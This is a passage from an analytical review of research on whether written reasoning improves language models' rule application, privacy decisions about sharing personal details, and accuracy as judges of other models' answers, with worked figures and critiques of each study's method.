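The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, because the company trained both from the same base model. V3 averaged 26.5% accuracy when answering directly, but only 12.8% with CoT. R1 averaged 26.8%. Training in reasoning seems to have recovered what V3 lost with CoT, but gained almost nothing beyond that. R1 also used about 13 times as many tokens as a direct answer, by the researchers' weighted count. Results varied by task, with R1 doing better than V3's direct answers on RAVEN (27.6% against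 21.1%) and worse on COGS (24.0% against 30.8%).

Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap on a sample of 440 grammar problems, where OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0%. These are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

More recent results make it doubtful that weak rule-finding is still a general problem. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best direct score on ARC, 17.3%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the current name for the same benchmark. The foundation used a different set of puzzles, and the score doesn't show how Opus 5 would do without reasoning. But a model that solves nearly all such puzzles must be good at finding their rules. It may still do badly when the examples are one person's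 privacy choices, which may not follow a tidy rule.

Other work from 2026 finds that reasoning still has uneven effects, although this work mostly varies how much a model reasons and does not compare written reasons with none. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped on questions about social intentions, which require looking past the literal meaning of the words. It hurt on some trick questions about physics or the scope of a phrase, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led it to a wrong one.

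In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models answered questions about what other people know or believe, and failed more often when they reasoned for longer. The extra length probably caused some of these failures, because limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced them. Question difficulty may also have contributed, since models reason for longer on harder questions. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the usual relationship as an inverted U, with accuracy rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer.

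### Choosing between gambles

If writing helps a model apply a known procedure, it should help with simple gambles, where the model can multiply each payoff by its probability and compare the totals. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* tested this with 20 models and three pairs of gambles. One pair was an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. The researchers asked for the choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They measured how closely each model's choices correlated with those of an agent that always picks the higher expected payoff.

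Most conversational models chose more like the ideal agent when they gave a one-sentence explanation than when they gave none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often made their choices less like the ideal agent's again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of explanation made its choices less like the ideal agent's. More than half of the models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in the same way as most conversational models, and two open models changed noticeably only when asked for mathematics.

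The researchers suggest that conversational models respond to the request by writing more without calculating any better, because they lack training in mathematical reasoning. The prompt's wording may also explain the result, since it asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which invites models to choose first. If they did, the arithmetic came too late to affect the choice. The study did not control the order of choice and explanation, so it provides little evidence about how the models would do if they calculated first.

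The standard is also strict. In one pair, the expected payoffs were $33.00 and $32.64. Choosing the lower one would lose only $0.36 on average, but it still reduces the correlation. A person who prefers a guaranteed $3,500 to a gamble worth $4,000 on average may also just dislike risk.

### Judging actions by a stated norm

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It audits NormAd-ETI, a test made up of 2,615 short stories about everyday etiquette in 75 countries. The model judges whether a character's action is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is correct if the norm paired with the story is irrelevant to the action. The prompt supplies a specific rule (such as greeting everyone before starting a conversation), a country with a general value, or only a country.

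Singh and colleagues tested two models, having each answer directly and also after writing a short rationale. One was a version of GPT-5.6 with its hidden reasoning switched off, so it did not reason before answering directly. The other was Gemma-4B, a small open model from Google that also answered without hidden reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The scores with a rationale are the direct scores plus the changes the researchers reported.

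| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.6: direct | GPT-5.6: rationale first | Gemma-4B: direct | Gemma-4B: rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | 89.5 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 84.2 |
| Country and general value | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Country only | 55.9 | 56.2 | 49.5 | 55.0 |

The rationale helped Gemma-4B with every kind of prompt. GPT-5.6 lost 2.5 points when the prompt gave a specific rule, and its changes with the other two kinds of prompt were too small to distinguish from chance.

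The changes in accuracy with a specific rule came almost entirely from the 797 stories whose correct answer was "neither". When GPT-5.6 wrote a rationale, it got about 72 fewer of these stories right, and about 65 fewer across all stories. Writing a rationale seems to have lowered its threshold for applying a rule, even one that was irrelevant to the story. Gemma-4B got about 103 more of the "neither" stories right when it wrote a rationale, and about 105 more across all stories.

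Singh and colleagues also asked the models only whether the rule was relevant to the action. The answer should not depend on whether the character behaved well, but Gemma-4B's often did. When it answered directly, it called the rule irrelevant 56 percentage points more often for unacceptable actions than for acceptable ones. Writing a rationale reduced the gap to 15 points. GPT-5.6 had almost no gap when answering directly, so writing a rationale could help it much less.

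The researchers ran each condition only once. Gemma-4B's two runs also used different software. One run restricted its output to a single letter, while the other had it write its reasoning and answer in separate fields, so some of its improvement may come from that change. GPT-5.6's runs differed only in the added field for a rationale, so its result is better controlled. GPT-5.6 lost accuracy even though the prompt stated the rule explicitly, so having a rule to apply does not guarantee that writing reasons will help.

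## Privacy tests in which reasoning changes how much is shared

In the etiquette test, writing a rationale made GPT-5.6 apply rules more readily, including irrelevant ones. Reasoning can similarly affect privacy decisions by making a model either more or less willing to share information of every kind.

Privacy tests often give a model a task, such as writing an email, along with a store of personal information. The task requires some of this information and the rest should stay private, so a model can fail by leaking a private detail or by omitting a necessary one. ConfAIde (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark based on contextual integrity, showed that models reveal private information in situations where people would not. Later researchers tested whether reasoning would help and got conflicting results, partly because some counted only leaks.

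### Assessing each detail before responding

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tested a prompt that makes a model reason about contextual integrity before it responds. The model first describes the task and its context. It then labels every personal detail it has as necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and justifies each label by the norms of the context. In the paper's example, an assistant booking a treatment appointment should pass on the patient's name and the doctor's referral but not the patient's full insurance details.

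The researchers tested this prompt on PrivacyLens, a benchmark for assistants that use tools and take actions such as sending a message. GPT-4o judged each assistant's final action. The leakage rate is the percentage of actions that reveal something sensitive, and helpfulness is a score from 0 to 3 for how well the action does what the user wanted. The adjusted leakage rate counts only actions that score 2 or 3 for helpfulness. The table shows results first without the reasoning prompt, then with it.

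| Model | Leakage rate (%) | Adjusted leakage rate (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.4 → 23.1 | 35.9 → 25.4 | 2.49 → 2.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.0 → 20.1 | 34.6 → 22.6 | 2.75 → 2.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.0 → 19.7 | 30.8 → 24.0 | 2.75 → 2.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 → 25.3 | 38.2 → 26.9 | 2.84 → 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 → 44.8 | 52.4 → 45.7 | 1.99 → 2.13 |
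| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 → 21.3 | 38.9 → 31.5 | 1.05 → 1.29 |

Leakage fell by 7 to 12 points in the Claude and Gemini models. Reasoning alone did little in Claude. Without the prompt, the model leaked about as often with thinking on (32.0%) as with it off (30.4%). The prompt lowered leakage in both cases, so its content seems to have mattered more than whether the model reasoned.

Besides asking for reasons, the prompt opens with a warning that it is critical not to share inappropriate data, and this warning may account for some of the drop. Giving the model the same warning but having it respond directly, without reasoning, would separate the two effects, but Lan and colleagues report no such test.

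### More caution or better judgment?

When leakage and helpfulness both fall, the model may just have become more cautious. Suppose a model has 100 details that its tasks need and 100 that should stay private. This table, with invented numbers, groups them by how the model classifies them.

| How the detail looks to the model | Needed details | Private details |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly fine to share | 60 | 5 |
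| Probably fine | 25 | 15 |
| Doubtful | 10 | 30 |
| Clearly wrong to share | 5 | 50 |

If the model shares everything in the first two rows, it includes 85 of the needed details and leaks 20 of the private ones. If a prompt makes it share only the first row, it leaks 5 private details but includes only 60 of the needed ones. The prompt has changed the model's operating point but not how it sorts the details. With better judgment, the model would place more of the private details in the lower rows, so it could leak less without leaving out more of the needed ones.

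The adjusted leakage rate is meant to deal with this problem by counting only helpful responses, so a model cannot improve its score by refusing every task. Gemini 2.5 Flash's leakage rate fell by about 32% of its original value, but its adjusted rate fell by only 22%, so part of the apparent gain came from unhelpful responses. Llama-3.1-8B's leakage rate rose with the prompt while its adjusted rate fell. The model gave more helpful responses, and so had more chances to leak, but a smaller share of those responses leaked.

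Caution can still lower the adjusted rate by changing which responses count. Suppose a model responds helpfully to 100 tasks and leaks in 16 of the 80 easy ones and 18 of the 20 hard ones, a rate of 34%. If it becomes cautious and gives useless responses to the hard tasks, only the easy ones count, and the rate falls to 20% even though the model handles them exactly as before. F1 scores have the same weakness when systems differ in coverage. A response can also omit a useful detail and still score 2 for helpfulness.

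Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and Qwen2.5-7B both leaked less and became more helpful, so greater caution is unlikely to explain their results. These results are the best evidence in the table that the prompt improved judgment, though they come from a single judge model.

### Giving reasons before filling in a form

*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) had already compared deciding directly with explaining first more cleanly, using models without built-in hidden reasoning. The assistants filled in web forms for invented people, for example to open a bank account or subscribe to a clothes shop's newsletter. In most versions, one call to the model, the supervisor, decided whether each field should be filled, and a second call filled in the approved ones. The supervisor could also ask the user.

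The researchers compared three kinds of supervisor. The first gave only a decision, the second explained its reasoning before deciding, and the third wrote an "information flow card" before deciding, listing the features that matter under contextual integrity, such as the recipient and the type of information.

In the table, leakage is the percentage of fields that the assistant filled although they should have stayed blank. Utility is the percentage of fields needing an answer that it filled correctly. Each cell gives leakage, then utility.

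| Model | Decision only | Explanation first | Flow card first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 1 / 66 | 0 / 56 | 4 / 72 |
| Gemini Ultra | 3 / 82 | 2 / 79 | 1 / 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 / 55 | 0 / 58 | 1 / 68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 / 66 | 0 / 57 | 0 / 66 |
| Mistral Small | 38 / 84 | 27 / 79 | 6 / 81 |
| Mistral Large | 1 / 76 | 0 / 73 | 1 / 84 |

An open-ended explanation lowered utility by 3 to 10 points in five of the six models. Leakage fell by 11 points in Mistral Small, and fell slightly or stayed at zero in the others. This looks like greater caution. Gemini Pro, for example, left many more necessary fields blank, while its leakage rate fell only from 1% to zero.

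The flow card did better. In five models, utility was at least as high as with a bare decision. Mistral Small's utility fell by 3 points, while its leakage fell from 38% to 6%. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models apply rules better than they find them, since a supervisor given a list of relevant features has less to work out than one that must explain its decision from scratch.

Many of these differences are small relative to the standard error for utility, which is usually 3 or 4 points. The reasoning supervisor also sometimes gave a decision with no explanation. When the researchers added a chain-of-thought instruction to it, utility recovered somewhat, but was still below that of the bare decision for four models and above it for two. The evidence therefore suggests that open-ended reasons reduce utility, but the case for a structured prompt is stronger.

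### Training a model to reason about privacy

Lan and colleagues also trained models to reason about contextual integrity through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. GPT-4 generated about 700 examples and divided the information in each into required and restricted items. The score for a response was

R = (required items included / all required items) − (restricted items included / all restricted items).

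A response without a properly marked reasoning passage scored −1. Otherwise, the reward depended only on which items appeared in the final response, so a model could get the full reward even if its reasoning was poor.

On PrivacyLens, Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate fell from 50.3% to 44.8% with the prompt and to 33.7% after training, while its helpfulness score stayed close to 2. On new examples of the kind used in training, the share of Mistral-7B's responses that included all the required information rose from 67.3% to 82.8%, and the share that kept out all the restricted information rose from 38.8% to 89.1%. If the model had only started sharing more or less information overall, one figure would have risen and the other fallen.

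The weights in the reward can also change the balance between privacy and helpfulness. When the researchers gave restricted items a quarter of the weight of required ones, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 38.5% of PrivacyLens cases and scored 2.12 for helpfulness. With the weights reversed, it leaked in 32.3% and scored 2.01.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) later applied the same reward and training data to three newer models. They tested the models on scenarios in which an assistant draws on tool results and memories of earlier interactions. They counted leaks and omissions separately, and called a response "clean" if it had neither.

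| Model | Leaks (%) | Omissions (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 → 45.2 | 49.4 → 54.4 | 18.9 → 24.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6 → 42.9 | 41.2 → 54.2 | 13.3 → 25.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1 → 38.3 | 53.4 → 61.5 | 19.1 → 21.9 |

Training reduced leaks by 18 to 32 points, but all three models also left out more of what the task needed. Tamber and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the models withholding relevant information. This explanation is compatible with the rise in clean responses, because a model that starts out sharing far too much can produce more of them just by becoming stricter.

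On the same measures, two models responded differently to a prompt asking for more care with private information. Claude Opus 4.7's leaks fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its omissions rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. GPT-5.5's leaks fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and its omissions barely changed (18.3% to 17.5%). Both models ran at high reasoning effort with and without the prompt, so switching reasoning on did not cause the drop in leaks.

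### When reasoning leads to more sharing

Without specific guidance on privacy norms, reasoning often makes models share more. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary models with the same models using CoT and with related models trained to reason. In their main test, an assistant decided whether to share one of 26 details about a person in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table. They measured utility by the appropriate details the assistant shared, and privacy by how often it kept inappropriate ones out of its answer.

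Both kinds of reasoning raised utility in most cases, although DeepSeek V3's utility fell from 49% to 26% with CoT. Reasoning did not always protect privacy. Four reasoning models based on Qwen 2.5 32B leaked more than the original, and one of them scored 27 points lower on privacy. Llama 3.3 70B also leaked more with CoT, as did the reasoning model based on it.

The researchers then examined the causes of 100 leaks in reasoning models' answers. In about 40%, the model had misunderstood the task or the norms of the situation. In another 16%, it justified sharing a detail by ranking it as less sensitive than others, and in 11% it assumed that whoever asked could be trusted. Gemini made a similar mistake about housemates in Flemings and colleagues' test.

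Longer reasoning had the opposite effect. Green and colleagues made three reasoning models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, and the privacy of their answers rose by nearly 10 points on average. Utility fell by 7.8 points in one model and 3.5 in another, and hardly changed in the third. But whenever a model was about to stop early, the researchers inserted a phrase such as "But, wait," to keep it going. They note that these phrases may lead the model to reconsider its conclusion and share less. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of the inserted phrases.

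In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 models in conversations between two software agents. Each agent had its own user's memories, and the first contacted the second about a task, such as negotiating with a landlord. The leakage rate is the share of details inappropriate to share that the first agent revealed, and completeness is the share of essential details it passed on.

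With thinking, Qwen3-8B leaked 2.2% of the inappropriate details and shared 33.0% of the essential ones, compared with 1.8% and 27.8% without it. Both rates rose by roughly a fifth, so the model seems to have become more willing to share in general.

The smaller pair, with 4 billion parameters, is harder to interpret because the paper gives two sets of figures for the non-thinking version. In one passage, it leaks 3.6% and completes 39.8%, slightly below the thinking version's 4.0% and 40.5%. In another, it leaks 4.7% and completes 45.6%, which are both higher than the thinking version's figures. The paper's averages across conversation partners appear to match the lower set, but Sharma and colleagues also say this pair shows that thinking alone does not determine leakage, which fits the higher set better. Their claim that thinking models consistently leak more is therefore supported by one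 clear pair and one doubtful one. Under either set of figures, the version that leaks more also shares more of what the task requires.

Lan and colleagues found a similar shift when they compared Qwen2.5-14B with a reasoning model derived from it. Before privacy training, the reasoning model included all the required information more often (73.4% against 67.2%) but withheld all the restricted information much less often (29.7% against 51.6%). They suspect its training on science and code weakened its understanding of everyday situations.

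A model that reasons only about how to complete a task may find uses for more and more of the information it holds. This would explain why prompts that direct the reasoning towards privacy norms reduce sharing instead. One prompt in *Loose Lips* told both agents to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before including any personal detail. Leakage fell, while completeness stayed at about 33%. The size of the fall is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Sharma and colleagues give an average fall of 61%, but they also report a largest drop of 2.0 percentage points and almost no change in four of the seven models, which is too little to produce that average.

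### Private information in the reasoning trace

A model may correctly withhold a private detail from its answer but still include it in its reasoning trace. For example, an assistant might refuse to give a restaurant the user's age after writing "the user's age is 34" in its reasoning. Green and colleagues told eight reasoning models to replace such details with placeholders in their traces. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders in about 5% of its traces, and the other seven did so in roughly 1% or fewer. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained actual private data.

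This information sometimes reached the other party. Models continued their reasoning in the visible answer 5.6% of the time on average, and one did so 26.4% of the time. An attacker could also extract the reasoning traces. In about a quarter of cases, the trace contained at least one private detail that the attacker could not get by extracting the model's initial instructions.

The researchers let each model finish reasoning, replaced the private details in its trace with placeholders, and then had it answer. On average, privacy rose by about 3 points, but utility fell by about 8. The researchers suggest that the placeholders made most models more cautious. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B gained no privacy, probably because they relied on the details in the prompt rather than those in the trace.

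Keeping traces as a record of how a model reached its decisions therefore creates a privacy problem. Under contextual integrity, showing a trace to an auditor is a new flow of information, so a user's permission to share a detail with a bank does not determine whether the auditor may see it.

### Disagreement over the right answer

All these tests need a label for each detail or decision, and people disagree about the labels. For the form-filling test, eight people judged whether each type of information was necessary for each kind of form. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues counted information as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed. They labeled nearly a third of the combinations "unsure", and for those fields they counted asking the user as the correct decision.

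*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared several standards on the same decisions. The study collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people on whether smartphone apps should get access to resources such as the camera, contacts or location. Six models with no information about the individual users matched the majority's choice on 75% to 86% of requests.

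Individual users' decisions were harder to predict. GPT-4o matched 66.5% of them without personal information and 70.4% when given a short statement of the user's privacy preferences. The statement also made the model stricter. It allowed access against the user's wishes in 10.4% of decisions, down from 16.4%, and refused access the user would have given in 19.2%, up from 17.2%. Results varied widely between users, and for some the statement made the model's predictions worse.

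The researchers then showed users some of the personalised model's decisions along with its reasons. In 611 cases, the model and the user had initially disagreed on whether to allow or deny access. Users accepted the model's decision and reasons in 49% of these cases, rejected them in 42%, and were unsure in the rest. They were more willing to accept a decision stricter than their own (about 60%) than a more permissive one (27%). Scoring the model against users' second answers instead of their first would therefore change nearly half of these 611 decisions from wrong to right.

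It is unclear whether the explanations helped users notice something they had missed or merely persuaded them. All users saw the decision together with its reasons and answered a single question about both. Showing some users only the decision, and others an equally fluent argument for the opposite decision, would help distinguish the two effects.

Flemings and colleagues, using only people's first answers, found that CoT hurt predictions based on a user's own history. Random errors in those answers would usually make a real difference between two prompts look smaller. If a fraction *e* of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a true difference in accuracy of *D* appears as *D*(1 − 2*e*). With 10% of labels wrong, a real loss of 4 points would appear as 3.2 points.

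Users' errors that lean in one direction can create a false difference in accuracy. Groschupp and colleagues included six requests that an app had no good reason to make, and users allowed 45% of them. A model that became more cautious and refused these requests would score lower against the users' answers, even though refusing was the safer choice. A reported loss of accuracy may therefore partly reflect users' careless approvals.

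PrivacyAlign bases its labels on several people's judgments of each response. 599 people provided 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs of responses. They marked leaks and omissions, chose the response they preferred, and explained their choice. Two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked information and 75.8% of the time on whether it omitted something relevant.

These figures look similar, but the second is much less impressive. Annotators marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement goes beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

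κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For omissions, κ is (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724), or about 0.12. For leaks, which annotators marked in more than half of responses, it is 0.56. The annotators also saw only the two responses, not everything the assistant knew, so they noticed an omission mostly when the other response included the missing detail. Claims about unnecessary withholding are therefore less certain than claims about leaks.

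Annotations can also help models judge new responses. Tamber and colleagues had four models look for leaks in new responses to scenarios that people had already annotated. When the models could see the earlier annotations, their average agreement with each other rose from a κ of 0.47 to 0.71. For omissions, it rose from 0.25 to 0.44. Agreement with the researchers' own labels for 60 responses, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.45 to 0.54 on leaks when the models saw annotations of the other response in the pair. The annotators' majority judgment scored 0.62. The annotations contained labels and preferences as well as written reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed.

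## Grading other models' answers

In several of the privacy tests, one model graded another. GPT-4o, for example, checked assistants' actions for leaks. Developers use such judge models to compare systems and to supply the reward when they train new ones. A judge either scores an answer or picks the better of two. Researchers test judges on pairs of answers that people have already compared, and count how often the judge prefers the same answer. If a judge writes out its reasons, a developer who doubts a verdict can read them, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether writing the reasons first makes the verdict better or worse.

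### Reading a score from the probabilities

When a judge scores an answer from 1 to 9, it first assigns a probability to each possible score. Most systems output the likeliest score and discard the other probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with taking the mean of the whole distribution:

mean = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9).

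In this invented example, a judge scores two answers to the same question.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of 8 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Most likely score | 7 | 7 |
| Mean score | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The most likely scores are tied, but the means correctly show that the judge leans towards B. If the judge writes its reasons first, it might write that each answer is accurate but short on detail, and then put all its probability on 7 both times. Both means would then be 7.0, so they would no longer rank B higher.

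Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Prometheus 2, which was trained specifically as a judge. The models compared 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, all of the latter being pairs on which the human raters agreed unanimously. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

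Ties explain nearly all of this advantage. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time without giving reasons, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean score picked the right answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as 0.5 points, so getting 0.72 instead on 17% of pairs adds about 3.7 percentage points, close to the actual difference of 4.0. Llama 3.1 8B tied on 35% of pairs, and the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 percentage point difference.

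### How chain of thought narrows the distribution

The researchers ran every judge with and without CoT, which here meant a brief explanation before the verdict. They also varied the format. The judge scored each answer in a separate prompt, scored both in one prompt, or picked the better one without scoring either. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with the direct result first and the CoT result second.

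| Model | Separate scores, most likely | Separate scores, mean | Both scores in one prompt, mean | Picking the better answer, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 / 85.1 | 88.0 / 87.4 | 87.6 / 87.1 | 90.5 / 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 / 69.6 | 79.3 / 72.7 | 76.8 / 72.1 | 68.6 / 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 / 60.4 | 72.1 / 63.8 | 71.0 / 68.1 | 59.1 / 63.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 / 64.3 | 75.2 / 64.6 | 70.8 / 70.5 | 48.8 / 69.7 |

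With separate scores, CoT lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the researchers used the mean, but by only 1.4 when they used the most likely score. This would be expected if CoT narrows the distribution, because taking the most likely score already discards the rest of the distribution. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 with CoT, and that of Llama's from 0.8 to 0.5.

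A narrower distribution can help when there is one right answer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same narrowing improved numerical reasoning. Narrowing does harm when the judge has only a slight preference and the explanation removes it.

All three small models did better with CoT when picking the better of two answers, the opposite of the previous result. The researchers suggest that comparing two answers at once is harder for a small model, so what it gains from reasoning outweighs the lost spread. Without CoT, Prometheus 2 scored 33.4% on MT-Bench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because it had learned to write feedback before a verdict. GPT-4o lost about two points with CoT on RewardBench but gained 1.4 on MT-Bench.

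Narrowing probably isn't the only way that writing first makes a judge less accurate. In another test, GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers, either directly or after writing out its preference for every pair. On one dataset, RM-Bench, the direct rankings agreed with the labels on 69.9% of pairs, and the rankings made after writing agreed on 62.4%. Both figures come from the text alone, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model's probabilities are interpreted.

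The narrowing also occurs within a single reasoning trace. If a judge graded the same answer ten times and gave it a 6, 7 or 8 in different runs, averaging the scores would restore some of the spread. Wang and colleagues used one trace per judgment and note that they did not try combining several. They also tried only one CoT prompt for each format. Part of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore come from relying on one short explanation.

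### Small judges that improve with reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, which tested three small Qwen3 models whose built-in reasoning users can switch on or off. The models had to pick the better of two RewardBench answers, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives their accuracy with reasoning off, then on. The Chat Hard category contains subtle comparisons, and the Reasoning category contains mathematics and code.

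| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. Without reasoning, seven worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy by only 4.5 points and took over four times as much computation as reasoning.

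Safety was the exception. A written rubric that described a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests brought the 4B model to 95.3% and the 1.7B model to 84.5% without reasoning, both well above what reasoning achieved. The rubric did not help the 0.6B model, which scored 44.0%. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' form-filling assistants also did better with a list of relevant features than with open-ended reasons.

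Jayarao and colleagues also added distractions to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, and checked whether the 4B model kept its verdict. Across all the distractions, it kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. Padding the worse answer with extra words changed the verdict most often, and in that test reasoning raised the share of verdicts kept from 73.9% to 83.5%.

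### Testing judges for consistency

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges without an answer key, because human preferences are an imperfect one. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 models compare every pair of answers in both orders. The instability score is the share of pairs on which a judge's choice changes with the order. A second score is the number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no ranking fits its verdicts.

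In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. The judges normally gave an explanation before their verdict, and the researchers then repeated the test with the verdict alone. Dropping the explanation made ten of the 13 judges less stable on the easy version. On the hard version, it made seven less stable and six more stable. Some of the results from the hard version follow.

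| Judge | Instability with explanation | Instability with verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.573 | 0.625 |

Feng and colleagues' figures only loosely support their conclusion that weaker judges need the explanation and top models don't. GPT-4o-mini, among the least stable judges when it gave explanations, improved without them. Qwen3 4B hardly changed, while the much larger Qwen3 30B got far worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have stayed steady because its hidden reasoning continued without the visible explanation.

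A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues report that, across their 13 models, less stable judges tended to make more errors on a test with human labels (a rank correlation of 0.89). But a prompt that makes one judge more stable may still leave its accuracy unchanged.

Having a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs of answers helped more than extra reasoning. It reduced the judge's instability by 16.1%. The researchers think judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. If so, some of the benefit of explanations may depend on keeping the criteria fixed, which a separate explanation for each pair doesn't do.

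### Models, tasks or scoring rules?

Scoring methods explain more of the disagreement between the papers than their titles suggest. On the mathematics and code questions in RewardBench, CoT lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% when the model scored answers separately and the researchers took the mean. CoT raised the same model's accuracy on the same questions from 64.6% to 78.3% when it picked the better answer. Jayarao and colleagues tested small models in this second format, where Wang and colleagues' small models also gained.

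A developer, however, can choose the format that suits each method. With the best format for each, every model scored higher on RewardBench when judging directly than with CoT, by 1.9 points for GPT-4o and by four or five for the others. On MT-Bench, the two methods were within half a point of each other for three models, and Prometheus 2 scored about three points higher when judging directly.

The kind of reasoning matters too. Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a brief explanation, while Qwen3's built-in reasoning is longer and comes from special training. No experiment here compares built-in reasoning with the mean of a direct judge's probabilities. Jayarao and colleagues combined several verdicts from the 4B model with reasoning off, a crude way to use its probabilities, but its average accuracy rose by only about a point. Reading the probabilities directly would therefore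 probably not have closed the ten-point gap.

Much of the remaining variation comes from the task. Jayarao and colleagues found that the 1.7B model gained 21 points on mathematics and code but none on safety, although the format was the same for both.

### Sending only some cases to reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar split when they ran Qwen3 judges of three sizes with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little, and some judges did worse with it.

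The researchers read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check something, such as the intermediate steps of a proof or whether a program was internally consistent. It was redundant for factual recall and short answers, where the better answer was obvious and the judge usually reached the same verdict with or without reasoning. It did harm when the judge widened the scope of the evaluation and based its verdict on irrelevant considerations. The researchers give examples of these patterns but do not count how often each occurred.

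They then built a router, RACER, that decides whether to turn reasoning on for each case. Its input is an embedding, a list of numbers representing the question and the two answers, and its output is the probability of using reasoning. To train it, the researchers had a judge assess each example in both modes and recorded whether each verdict was right (*r* is 1 or 0) and how many tokens it took (*c*, which is about 1 for a direct verdict). The router learns to maximize the number of correct verdicts while keeping the average number of tokens within a limit *C*.

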